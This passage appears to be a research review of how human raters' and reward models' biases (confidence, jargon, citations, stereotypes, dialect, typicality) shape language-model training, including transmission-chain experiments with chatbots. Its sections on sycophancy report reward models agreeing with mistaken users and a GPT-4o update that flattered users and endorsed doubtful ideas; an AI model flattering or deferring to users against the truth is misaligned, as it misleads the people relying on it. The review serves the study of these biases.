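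Other experiments found no effect. In one, children were equally likely to copy the pointless actions of an adult whom others watched and one whom others ignored. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that support for prestige bias is mixed. They suggest that people rely on prestige mainly when a task is difficult and matters to them. This could explain why famous names had no detectable effect when Acerbi and Tehrani asked people to choose between quotations, since anyone can decide which quotation they find more inspiring. If they are right, raters would rely more on signs of prestige when judging an answer to a hard medical question than when judging a joke.

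Expertise doesn't always keep people from being swayed by prestige. In another experiment, learning that portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York made art experts appreciate them more but had little influence on laypeople. Portraits have no factual errors to find, though, so an expert checking a medical answer may behave differently.

Berl and colleagues compared prestige and content biases in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*. Their 163 British and American participants listened to two invented creation stories and retold each from memory. One story was in Received Pronunciation, a prestigious English accent, and the other was in a less prestigious regional accent (West Country for British listeners, inland Southern for Americans).

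Prestige was the weakest of the biases that had a significant effect on recall. Hearing a statement in the prestigious accent rather than the regional one multiplied the odds of recalling it by 1.16. Survival content multiplied the odds by 1.86, and content that broke biological expectations multiplied them by 7.56. If people recalled 14 per cent of ordinary statements in the regional accent, they would recall about 16 per cent in the prestigious accent. They would recall about 23 per cent of statements about survival in the regional accent.

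A prestigious accent helped listeners remember statements most when the statements had no special content, apart from those about everyday social interaction. Berl and colleagues suggest that people rely on prestige when the content gives them no reason to pay attention. By analogy, signs of authority might sway raters most when two answers are otherwise hard to choose between. However, the experiment measured memory after one hearing, not belief or approval. An accent may also be a poor sign of expertise, since listeners might trust a rural accent more on a subject such as farming.

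### What could stand in for a prestigious author?

Jiménez and Mesoudi divide the cues to prestige into two groups. The first group comes from other people's behaviour, such as how much attention they pay to a person or how often they copy that person. The second comes from the person's own appearance and behaviour, including confidence, job titles and expensive clothes. Cues from other people's behaviour are harder to fake, but raters normally don't see them, because they judge two new answers without knowing what other raters chose.

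An answer's text can sound certain, use specialist terms, cite sources, look professionally edited or sound like the product of a famous company. A rater could treat any of these as a sign of an expert author, but each can also appeal to raters for reasons unrelated to prestige. For example, citations let the reader check a claim, and good formatting makes an answer easier to read.

Confidence is an especially imperfect sign of knowledge. People who know a subject tend to talk about it more confidently, and groups tend to give assertive members higher rank. But anyone can act confident, and overconfident people attract followers who would have been better off with a more modest expert. A language model can produce a confident sentence as easily as a hesitant one, whether or not the claim is true. Confident wording such as "This is certainly safe" also makes a claim about the world, whereas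 a sign of prestige such as a professor's title describes the speaker. A rater may prefer the confident answer simply because it is clearer and easier to act on.

There is little evidence on whether a model's brand influences raters. On sites such as Arena, voters don't know which models they are judging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five reward models' scores depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Some styles raised the score and others lowered it. A reward model could pick up this sensitivity to style even if none of its raters recognised or admired the company behind an answer.

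### Confident answers hide their mistakes

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how a confident tone affects human ratings. They had language models write 1,500 different summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some more assertive or more cautious, and others more complex or simpler. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of these outputs, another looked for specific errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex they were.

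The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Overall, the crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors and inconsistencies that the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

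Rated quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't establish cause, since raters may like assertive answers or may find good answers more assertive. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. One model, instructed to be cautious, answered a question about making sloe gin with a disclaimer that it knew little about the subject and a recipe for ordinary gin, which a rater would be right to mark down. Cautious instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, although the researchers excluded refusals from their main comparison.

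The result about missed errors is more convincing because the researchers and the crowdworkers judged the same texts. Its main weakness is that the researchers made the "expert" judgments themselves and knew what they were testing. If the result is right, asking raters to focus on accuracy would not fully solve the problem, because crowdworkers missed these errors even when asked to look for them.

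Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with a Cohere model that learned from preference scores in a different way. When answers were rated equal in quality, Llama 2's sounded more assertive. This fits the idea that RLHF increases confidence faster than quality, but the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Reward models penalise doubt

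The same kind of bias appears in much newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the leading model on a public benchmark, on questions with known answers. They began some answers with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", and left the others direct.

Some preference for directness is sensible, because doubt makes a correct answer less useful. In a wrong answer, though, doubt is a useful warning. A good reward model should therefore prefer any correct answer to any wrong one, and a hesitant wrong answer to a direct wrong one. All five models preferred the direct wrong answer, and their accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer expressed doubt.

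In another test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence. Ideally, a reward model would prefer the "high" label on questions where it can identify the right answer, and lower labels elsewhere. The correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it identified the right answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still treat the problem as unsolved. In *BiasReducer*, they include confidence among the superficial features that can raise a reward without making an answer more correct.

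These results show that the bias persists in reward models, but they don't show that raters caused it. Careful raters could produce it by accident if the hesitant answers they reject are often vague or wrong. Something similar may have happened with words for minority groups. A developer could investigate this by showing raters the pairs Fein and colleagues used. If the raters preferred hesitant correct answers to direct wrong ones and the reward model did not, the problem would lie in what the reward model had learned from raters.

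### Jargon and citations

Reward models can depart far from people's choices when answers contain technical vocabulary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example in which a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure is rewritten to mention "hemodynamic homeostasis". The study examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.18 points in the Bradley–Terry formula.

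Even this small advantage may not come from the jargon itself, because experts' answers contain more technical terms and may also be better. When the researchers added jargon to an answer and tried to keep everything else the same, people's choices favoured jargon less than the choices in the training data did. Four reward models trained on that data scored the version with jargon higher much more often than people chose it, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs of answers.

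Professional-looking structure had a larger advantage in the same data, with answers that used lists or similar formatting winning 65.5 per cent of comparisons against answers that didn't. In the controlled pairs, people and reward models mostly agreed about structure. Since lists can help people find what they need, the preference for structure is weak evidence for prestige bias.

Citations are closer to prestige, because citing an expert gives an answer some of the expert's authority. According to *Search Arena* (2025), users of AI systems that search the web tend to prefer answers with more citations. They rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported a claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the paper's statistical model). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

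Researchers who judged answers to scientific questions behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. With answer length and the amount of unique content held constant, having one standard deviation more citations than its rival lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. An equivalent increase in the diversity of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points. A much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with doctoral-level training showed effects in the same direction. Those judges also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

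Expertise may explain the difference. The researchers could open the cited papers and were better able to judge the content, so they had less need to rely on citations as a shortcut. Or too many references may have made the answers tiring to read. But the two analyses also differed in their systems, questions and statistical controls, so they don't establish that expertise removes the effect.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same comparisons, without being able to look up the sources. An equivalent increase in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, several times the effect on the researchers. Extra citations lowered that chance by 12.8 points with a model trained specifically to compare answers, while the number of citations had no significant effect on two others. Replacing human raters with AI ones could therefore change the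 effect of citations without removing it.

Neither analysis of human choices measured how prestigious the cited sources were, so a preference for citations could be a preference for evidence of any kind. A more direct test would show raters two answers that make the same claim with the same quotation, one citing a famous medical journal and the other an obscure website. Some claims would need to be outside the journal's field, such as one about medieval music, because raters have good reason to trust the journal more on medicine.

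Researchers could use the same design to test claimed expertise by adding or removing a phrase such as "as a cardiologist". Titles may matter in human communication. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention an exploratory analysis in which anti-vaccination messages from doctors had an especially strong influence on people's decisions.

### Agreement with the user

A rater with a prestige bias defers to the apparent source of an answer, whereas a sycophantic chatbot defers to the user. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners flatter experts to gain access to them. When a chatbot flatters a person who came to it for information, the source flatters the learner instead.

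Raters' biases toward authority and toward agreement can conflict. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds, a rater impressed by authority should favour a confident correction, while one who likes agreement should favour an answer that accepts the mistake. A confident answer that agrees with the user would appeal to both, so researchers need to vary confidence and agreement separately.

Paid raters usually judge replies to someone else's messages. They may still reward agreement with the user because they share the user's belief, because contradiction seems rude, or because they cannot tell that the user is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preferences. But in the controlled pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more sycophantic answer only about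 half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

These findings may both be right, because one answer in a pair often included effusive praise, such as a remark about the user's "insightful question". People can dislike obvious flattery and still prefer an answer that confirms what the user thinks.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to agreement with the user. They first found questions that each model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

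| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A model that ignored mistaken suggestions would score zero in the middle column. Some failures, however, look more like confusion than sycophancy. DeBERTa, an older model, agreed with the user about as often when the user was right as when the user was wrong. When the user suggested the correct answer it had already given, it still abandoned that answer 40 per cent of the time.

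The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models. Their agreement with mistaken users still ranged from 24 to 43 per cent. This is further evidence that the starting model influences the scores.

### How approval enters training

In the research that Shapira and colleagues review, sycophancy often increases when developers train a language model on preferences, and it tends to be worse in larger models. They point out that most of this evidence is observational and often leaves unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. Their own mathematical analysis suggests one possible explanation, that training amplifies a bias raters' choices introduced into the reward.

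Experiments that change the reward give stronger evidence about the last step, from the reward to the trained model. Liu and colleagues edited a reward model to make it depend less on superficial features, then trained two small language models with the original and edited versions. Training with the edited version made the models less sycophantic and less wordy, and an AI judge rated the quality of their answers as comparable. This shows that the reward affects how sycophantic the trained model becomes, but not that the problem began with human raters.

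In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users excessively and endorsed doubtful ideas. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and the update's other changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as attributing the problem to too much weight on short-term preferences.

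The update is good evidence that user approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had made several changes at once. The feedback also differed from that in most of the studies above. The users who pressed thumbs-up were being praised themselves, whereas paid raters usually read praise meant for someone else. Users also rated a single answer, so they could reward flattery without ever seeing a more honest alternative.

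## Do raters favour familiar, stereotyped, social or threatening content?

People tend to rate answers with predictable wording as more helpful, even among answers they consider equally correct. This is the best-tested of the remaining biases. Researchers have tested whether reward models favour stereotyped content, but not whether the raters behind them do, and the results depend on the kind of stereotype. No published study appears to have directly tested whether raters or reward models favour social information or warnings about unlikely dangers.

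### Familiar wording

Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for the preference for predictable text. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model assigns to it. Typical answers may also be more accurate, so to separate the two, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

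Raters found the more typical answer more helpful more often than not. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models measured typicality. That would raise an even chance to about 59 per cent. Typicality also predicted helpfulness across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness.

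Even when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, which are good reasons to prefer it. The analysis of matched pairs also did not adjust for length. Later words in a long text are often easier to predict, so longer answers may count as more typical, and raters tend to like longer answers anyway.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and checked which answer in each pair five smaller base models assigned a higher probability. The more probable answer was the preferred one in 52 to 62 per cent of cases across the four datasets, and in 52 to 56 per cent in one of them, which contained summaries that people had compared. This evidence is weaker because the answers were not matched for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 had supplied the preferences.

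### Does typicality bias narrow a model's answers?

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, used earlier for two equally good jokes, typicality breaks the tie, so training makes the likelier joke even likelier. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' preference for typical text more closely.

The direction of this effect follows from the formula, but its size is less certain. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated the strength of the bias, α, from the average log-probability per token. For a 20-token joke, their estimate of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 20, giving about 0.03. If one joke was three times as likely as another before training, it would be 3.2 times as likely afterwards with a penalty τ of 0.5, and 5.6 times as likely with a much weaker penalty of 0.05. Typicality bias could therefore narrow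 a model's answers a lot or hardly at all, depending on how developers train it.

Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when asked for several responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The models had evidently kept much of their ability to vary their answers, but this doesn't show that raters caused their usual answers to vary less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers can leave a model either less or more diverse than the text it should imitate, while training on preferences tends to reduce diversity.

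### Familiar wording and familiar ideas

A transmission bias for familiar content applies to ideas, such as the expectations that reshaped the story in Bartlett's experiment. Raters would show this bias by choosing the answer with the more familiar idea.

A base model may assign a sentence a low probability because it uses rare words or because it describes a surprising event. Similarly, Christian and colleagues found that reward models often score common words higher, which could reflect the familiarity of the words or of the ideas they express. Researchers could separate the effects of wording and ideas by describing an expected event and a surprising one, each in both plain and unusual language. Probability also reflects what is common in the model's training text, which may not be what is familiar to a particular rater.

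Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, provide a little evidence on whether raters favour familiar ideas. They used a neural network to find recurring differences between the paired answers in seven preference datasets, and a language model to describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday choices, answers that recommended off-the-beaten-path options were chosen 7 percentage points less often. This may be because raters preferred the familiar, or because well-known options suit most people better.

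### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers used automatic rules to change the grammar and spelling of prompts and answers from the benchmark RewardBench, which are mostly in mainstream American English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

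The 17 reward models were, on average, 4 percentage points less accurate at identifying the better answer in the translated pairs, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the translations lower than the originals, with standardised differences (d) from 0.44 to 1.03. They scored a mainstream reply higher than an AAL one even when the user's message was in AAL.

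On texts that people had written, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the AAL version and two showed no significant preference. Most of these texts were social media posts, which the models scored without a prompt, which is an unusual task for them. The automatic translations are also imperfect. One contains "uploat" instead of "upload", and a reward model might penalise such spellings as mistakes. The large differences in the translated pairs may therefore overstate the bias against the dialect as people write it.

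The study didn't test raters. It suggests that reward models may do worse on AAL partly because preference datasets contain little of it, which could happen even if no rater disliked it. It is also unclear whether users want a chatbot to copy their dialect. In another study the paper cites, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Stereotypes

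A low score for a dialect is a response to how a text is written, whereas a stereotype is a claim about a group that people can express in any dialect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured preferences for stereotypes with StereoSet, a dataset that offers different continuations of a short context. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) includes an item about an Arab man from the Middle East. In the stereotyped continuation he is probably a terrorist, and in the anti-stereotyped one he is a pacifist.

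Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, and examined five in detail. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model scored the stereotype higher, calculated from their results. It lists Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, and the range across all five.

| Stereotype about | Pairs | Skywork-8B | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% | 52–67% |
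| Profession | 827 | 58% | 48–61% |
| Race | 976 | 43% | 33–50% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% | 33–46% |

Across all pairs, Skywork-8B favoured the stereotype 51 per cent of the time. It looks unbiased on average only because its preferences in different categories cancel out. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured stereotypes about professions, and none significantly favoured anti-stereotypes in either category. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

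Typicality bias could explain the preference for gender and occupational stereotypes, because stereotyped sentences are often more predictable. But it would also predict a preference for racial and religious stereotypes. These may score lower because they are more often openly insulting, and developers train models to avoid insults. For example, a sentence that calls someone a terrorist instead of a pacifist may fit a stereotype better, but it is also more insulting.

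Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data counteract some stereotypes better than others, but they didn't examine raters' choices. The starting model may explain part of the pattern, because the language model family a reward model was built on predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark score did. Elle tested seven other reward models and also found preferences for stereotypes, but these differed between models.

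The wording of the prompt matters too. One of the five models, InternLM2-7B, favoured the anti-stereotype in 59 per cent of pairs. When the researchers explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the model favoured the stereotype in 55 per cent.

A reward model can also favour a group without favouring stereotypes about it. In another test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the pronoun in sentences about people in various occupations. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 per cent of pairs. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between the pronouns, but of the five models it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes.

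A model can also avoid stereotypes but still penalise dialect. OffsetBias-8B and InternLM2-20B were among the models that avoided stereotypes most strongly, yet in the *Rejected Dialects* tests both scored the African American Language (AAL) translations well below the originals (d = 0.68 and 0.78).

None of these experiments shows whether raters prefer stereotypes. Researchers could test this by giving raters full answers that differ only in one detail, such as whether the nurse in a story is a man or a woman. In transmission chains, stereotypes gained their advantage mainly over several retellings, so the effect on a single choice could be small.

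### Social information and threats

Tests of reward models have concentrated on other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, covers length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Movva and colleagues analysed datasets with some related features, but raters didn't consistently favour those features. Reddit users tended to prefer answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while raters in Community Alignment tended to reject them. Reddit users also favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, by 10 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the effect of emphasising community or social relationships varied with raters' politics.

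These are correlations between broad features and choices. Criticising a plan is different from warning about an unlikely injury, and an encouraging anecdote may contain no gossip. Relevance can also affect choices. Community Alignment answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, but Movva and colleagues think this was mainly because sustainability had little to do with the questions. Raters might reject an irrelevant warning for the same reason, even if threats attract their attention.

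Testing whether raters favour social content would require two answers that explain the same thing equally well. To explain a feedback loop, one answer could describe two colleagues who each grow more suspicious in response to the other's suspicion. The other could describe melting ice that exposes dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. Both examples are concrete and have the same causal structure, so a preference for the answer about colleagues would be harder to attribute to a better story.

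To test whether raters favour threatening content, researchers could show them answers to a user who asks how to make garden compost. The answers would give the same correct instructions and differ only in one added sentence of equal length. One would warn that compost very rarely causes a serious lung infection, and another would say that a large heap sometimes steams on cold mornings. A third could mention something unpleasant but harmless, such as the smell, to separate a preference for threats from a preference for negative content. People other than the raters would first need to check that the added sentences were equally accurate and relevant, and that only the first described a danger.

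Before using their product descriptions, Boyer and Parren had 55 people rate the key sentences for danger and negative tone. For a washing machine, people rated the threatening sentence as clearly more dangerous than the merely negative one, and 67 per cent of participants later judged the writer who included it to be more competent. For a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, the two sentences differed much less in how dangerous they seemed, and the writers of the threatening versions were chosen only 43 and 49 per cent of the time. A test of raters could likewise miss a real bias if its warnings were too weak, which is why such checks matter.

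### When is it reasonable to prefer the warning?

Equal accuracy, length and relevance do not make two answers equally useful. A warning about a serious infection may help a gardener more than a remark about steam, so raters who choose it may be right. Let p be the probability of the harm, H its size, e the proportion of the harm that the warning would prevent, and k the average cost of the warning to a reader. This cost includes time, worry and any benefits that people miss because the warning puts them off. The warning is worth including if

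p·e·H > k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of infection is 1 in 100,000, an infection takes away 10,000 days of healthy life, and the warning would prevent half of cases. The expected benefit is 0.05 days, or 72 minutes, per reader. That easily justifies spending a minute putting on gloves. If an infection took away only 10 days, the expected benefit would be about four seconds, and the warning would probably not be worth reading.

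The answer can also change with the user. Someone with a weakened immune system faces a higher p, and someone who asked about risks has already said they want this information. A warning that discourages a useful medical treatment may have a much larger k than one that leads a gardener to wear gloves.

Researchers could avoid estimating these quantities by varying only the stated probability of harm. If raters choose the warning because it is useful, they should choose it less often as the risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. If their preference hardly changes, they are probably responding more to the mention of danger than to the size of the risk.

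## Do language models pass on the same content as people, and is feedback the cause?

When researchers first tested ChatGPT in a transmission chain, it kept much the same content as people do. But OpenAI had already trained that version on human feedback, so the result can't show whether the model's preferences came from raters or from the text it was first trained on. Later studies with other models found different patterns, including a tendency to make unhappy messages more hopeful. Feedback could explain some of this, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

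### ChatGPT in a transmission chain

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reused materials from five experiments with people. The researchers asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, leaving out information if necessary, and then to shorten its own summary in the same way. Most of the experiments had five chains of three steps each. The researchers preregistered their predictions (recorded them publicly in advance), and the results matched them in all five experiments.

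| Content compared | Advantage in ChatGPT's summaries |
|---|---|
| Details that fit a gender stereotype, over details that don't | 0.058 |
| Negative events, over positive ones | 0.117 |
| Ambiguous events that became negative, over other outcomes | 0.183 |
| Social information, over non-social | 0.321 |
| Threats, over other statements about a product | 0.523 |
| Negative statements about a product, over neutral ones | 0.070 |
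| Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive content, over other content | 0.076 |

The figures are differences in the proportion that survived, so ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than of the positive ones. All are statistically significant. The large figure for threats comes from a slightly different task, in which ChatGPT passed on statements about a product to help a friend who was thinking of buying it.

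ChatGPT differed from people in two ways. It retained scandalous gossip better than everyday social information, whereas the original human experiment found no significant difference between the two. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, while people in the original chains were at first better at retaining details that broke the stereotype.

Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so a single summary is enough to reveal the biases. A language model has the whole text while it writes, so forgetting can't explain what it leaves out. In this respect its task is more like a rater's than like retelling a story from memory.

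The main weakness is the small amount of material. Five runs of one model on one story differ only by chance, so a significant result would probably recur with the same story and request, but it is weak evidence about other stories. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also didn't vary the wording of the request, although they thought it unlikely that their wording alone had produced the biases.

### Had ChatGPT already learned from feedback?

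Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that evolution cannot have given a language model its biases directly. They suggest an indirect route in which people's biases influence which stories survive and spread, those stories end up in books and websites, and the model learns from that text. In their view, a language model's bias can only come from its training material, which they describe as about 45 terabytes of text from the web, books and Wikipedia. They mention human feedback only as a feature of the later ChatGPT-4.

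In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave a different account of the first version. The company had already used several rounds of RLHF, starting with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote the example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked the responses.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, released a few weeks after the launch. OpenAI's post doesn't describe every later update, but there is no reason to think the company had removed the effects of this training. The biases could therefore have come from the original text, the trainers' example conversations, their rankings or a combination.

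OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Trainers' preferences could in principle also make a model favour threats or gossip.

The experiment therefore shows that a finished chatbot had these biases, but not when it acquired them. Running the same chains on GPT-3.5 before and after it was trained on feedback would have been much more informative.

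### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found a different pattern in a much longer experiment. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent.

In one of their studies, the researchers wrote five versions of a social media post by someone who leaves a job after five years and moves to Seattle for a new one, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, they asked the model to share the message with a human reader instead. Another language model judged which of the five emotions best described each text.

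| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Only 16 per cent of the disgusted posts still counted as disgusted after ten retellings, and by the end 61 per cent had become hopeful and 33 per cent anxious. Anxiety persisted through a hundred retellings, but a single rewrite for a human reader turned 55 per cent of the anxious posts into hopeful ones.

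The judge had to choose one of the five emotions and could not answer "neutral", so it might have counted a bland message about a new job as hopeful. But this can't explain the whole change, because the judge also rated how positive each text was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The anxious posts scored between 2 and 2.6 before the rewrite and 5.1 after it.

These results don't contradict those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield. Their story contained both good and bad events, so ChatGPT had to favour some over others. Each of Ghafouri and Ferrara's posts expressed one main emotion, which didn't have to compete with another in the same text. Another of their studies suggests that this competition matters. When they put four political arguments into one text, the model preserved more of the arguments they had classified as strong than of the weak ones. When each argument was in its own text, the difference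 was small for one issue and slightly reversed for the other. The high survival of anxiety and anger therefore doesn't show that Gemini is biased towards negative content over positive.

The chains also give some evidence about confidence, which raters and reward models often favour. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. The most assertive texts changed more than the most hesitant ones, so retelling didn't make every version sound more certain. In a separate news story, however, expressions of doubt tended to disappear within a step or so, often while the claims they qualified survived.

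### Does the shift to hope come from feedback?

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that asking the model to write for a human activated habits it learned while being trained to be helpful, and that the model treated "helpful" as "positive". Their explanation fits what is known about feedback. Raters usually judge answers meant for human users, so a habit learned from them should be strongest when the model addresses a human. Several reward models score positive wording higher, and training can amplify even a slight preference among raters.

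People's reactions to the finished texts also fit this explanation. In follow-up surveys of about 200 participants each, people found texts that had passed through the chains more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them. If raters have the same impression, their choices will reward this style. But the participants were not rating answers for training, and the surveys didn't trace how the model had learned to write this way.

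The shift could have other causes. People tend to be more positive with strangers, and Gemini might have learned this habit from ordinary text, without feedback from raters. Developers might also have written guidelines or example answers that encouraged a supportive tone.

The two requests differed in wording as well as audience. One asked the model for the important parts of a message, and the other asked it to share the message. Ghafouri and Ferrara could have separated the effects of wording and audience by using the same request both times and changing only "AI agent" to "human reader". They also tested only a finished model, so they can't show which stage of training produced the change.

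Other chain experiments suggest that results from one model may not hold for others. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked changes in the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as language models passed them on. Texts tended to drift towards particular levels of these properties, called attractors, which depended on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size.

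### Fear in news summaries

Browser summaries show what happens to negative content in a product that people use. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. Automated classifiers labelled the tone of the articles and the 41,331 summaries.

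| Tone | Reduced, among articles that had it | Introduced, among articles that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |
| Fear, immigration articles | 17% | 22% |
| Fear, Israel and Middle East articles | 18% | 20% |
| Fear, crime articles | 17% | 18% |

All three kinds of negative tone mostly fell. On three topics involving threats, the browsers introduced fear at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it, but none of these differences was close to statistically significant.

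The percentages are also shares of different totals. Across all topics, 10,693 articles expressed fear and only 3,084 did not, so the average browser reduced fear in about 2,270 summaries and introduced it in about 360. Fear was probably reduced more often than it was introduced on the threatening topics too, because most articles on such topics are likely to express some fear already. Labelling errors may explain some of the changes in both directions, since the fear labels matched human judgments only 74 per cent of the time.

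To find out how summaries become more frightening, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries all did. The usual cause was compression, in which the summaries stated a criticism or danger directly and dropped the qualifications around it. In one case, the article began by reporting that firefighters had brought a fire under control, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out. A model could do this without any bias toward threats, just by putting events in chronological order.

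The results are compatible with ChatGPT's preference for negative events, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events ChatGPT kept, while Xia and colleagues measured the tone of the text. A summary can mention every death in a news report and still replace angry language with neutral language.

Xia and colleagues say they can't tell from their audit why the tone changed. Each browser combines a language model with instructions and policies that outsiders can't see. The products also differed, with Edge reducing anger in 73 per cent of the articles that expressed it and Comet in 42 per cent. Edge usually introduced its text as a clear, concise summary, but sometimes as a "neutral" one. The word "neutral" may come from a hidden instruction or a learned habit, and only Microsoft could easily find out which.

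### Possible sources of a bias

A bias in a finished chatbot can come from any stage of its training or from the request, and these sources can reinforce or cancel one another.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Original training text | The bias is present before any feedback, and differs between base models |
| Example answers | It appears after the model learns from examples but before it learns from comparisons |
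| Raters' own preferences | It changes when different raters judge the same answers under the same guidelines |
| Written guidelines | It changes when the same raters follow different rules |
| The prompt | It changes when the same finished model receives a different request |

Of the possible causes, the prompt is the easiest to test, and it can have a large effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour, repeated a telephone-game experiment in which models had been told to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without that phrase, the messages moved away from the original significantly faster. The difference between these chains and chains of models told to be inaccurate wasn't statistically significant.

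The audit also raises the possibility that models recognise a famous experiment and behave in line with its published results. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2 per cent of cases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used published materials from well-known studies, so ChatGPT's training data might have included accounts of some of them. Their short request did not reveal the purpose of the experiment, but the stories could have. Using newly written stories would avoid this problem.

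### What reward models inherit

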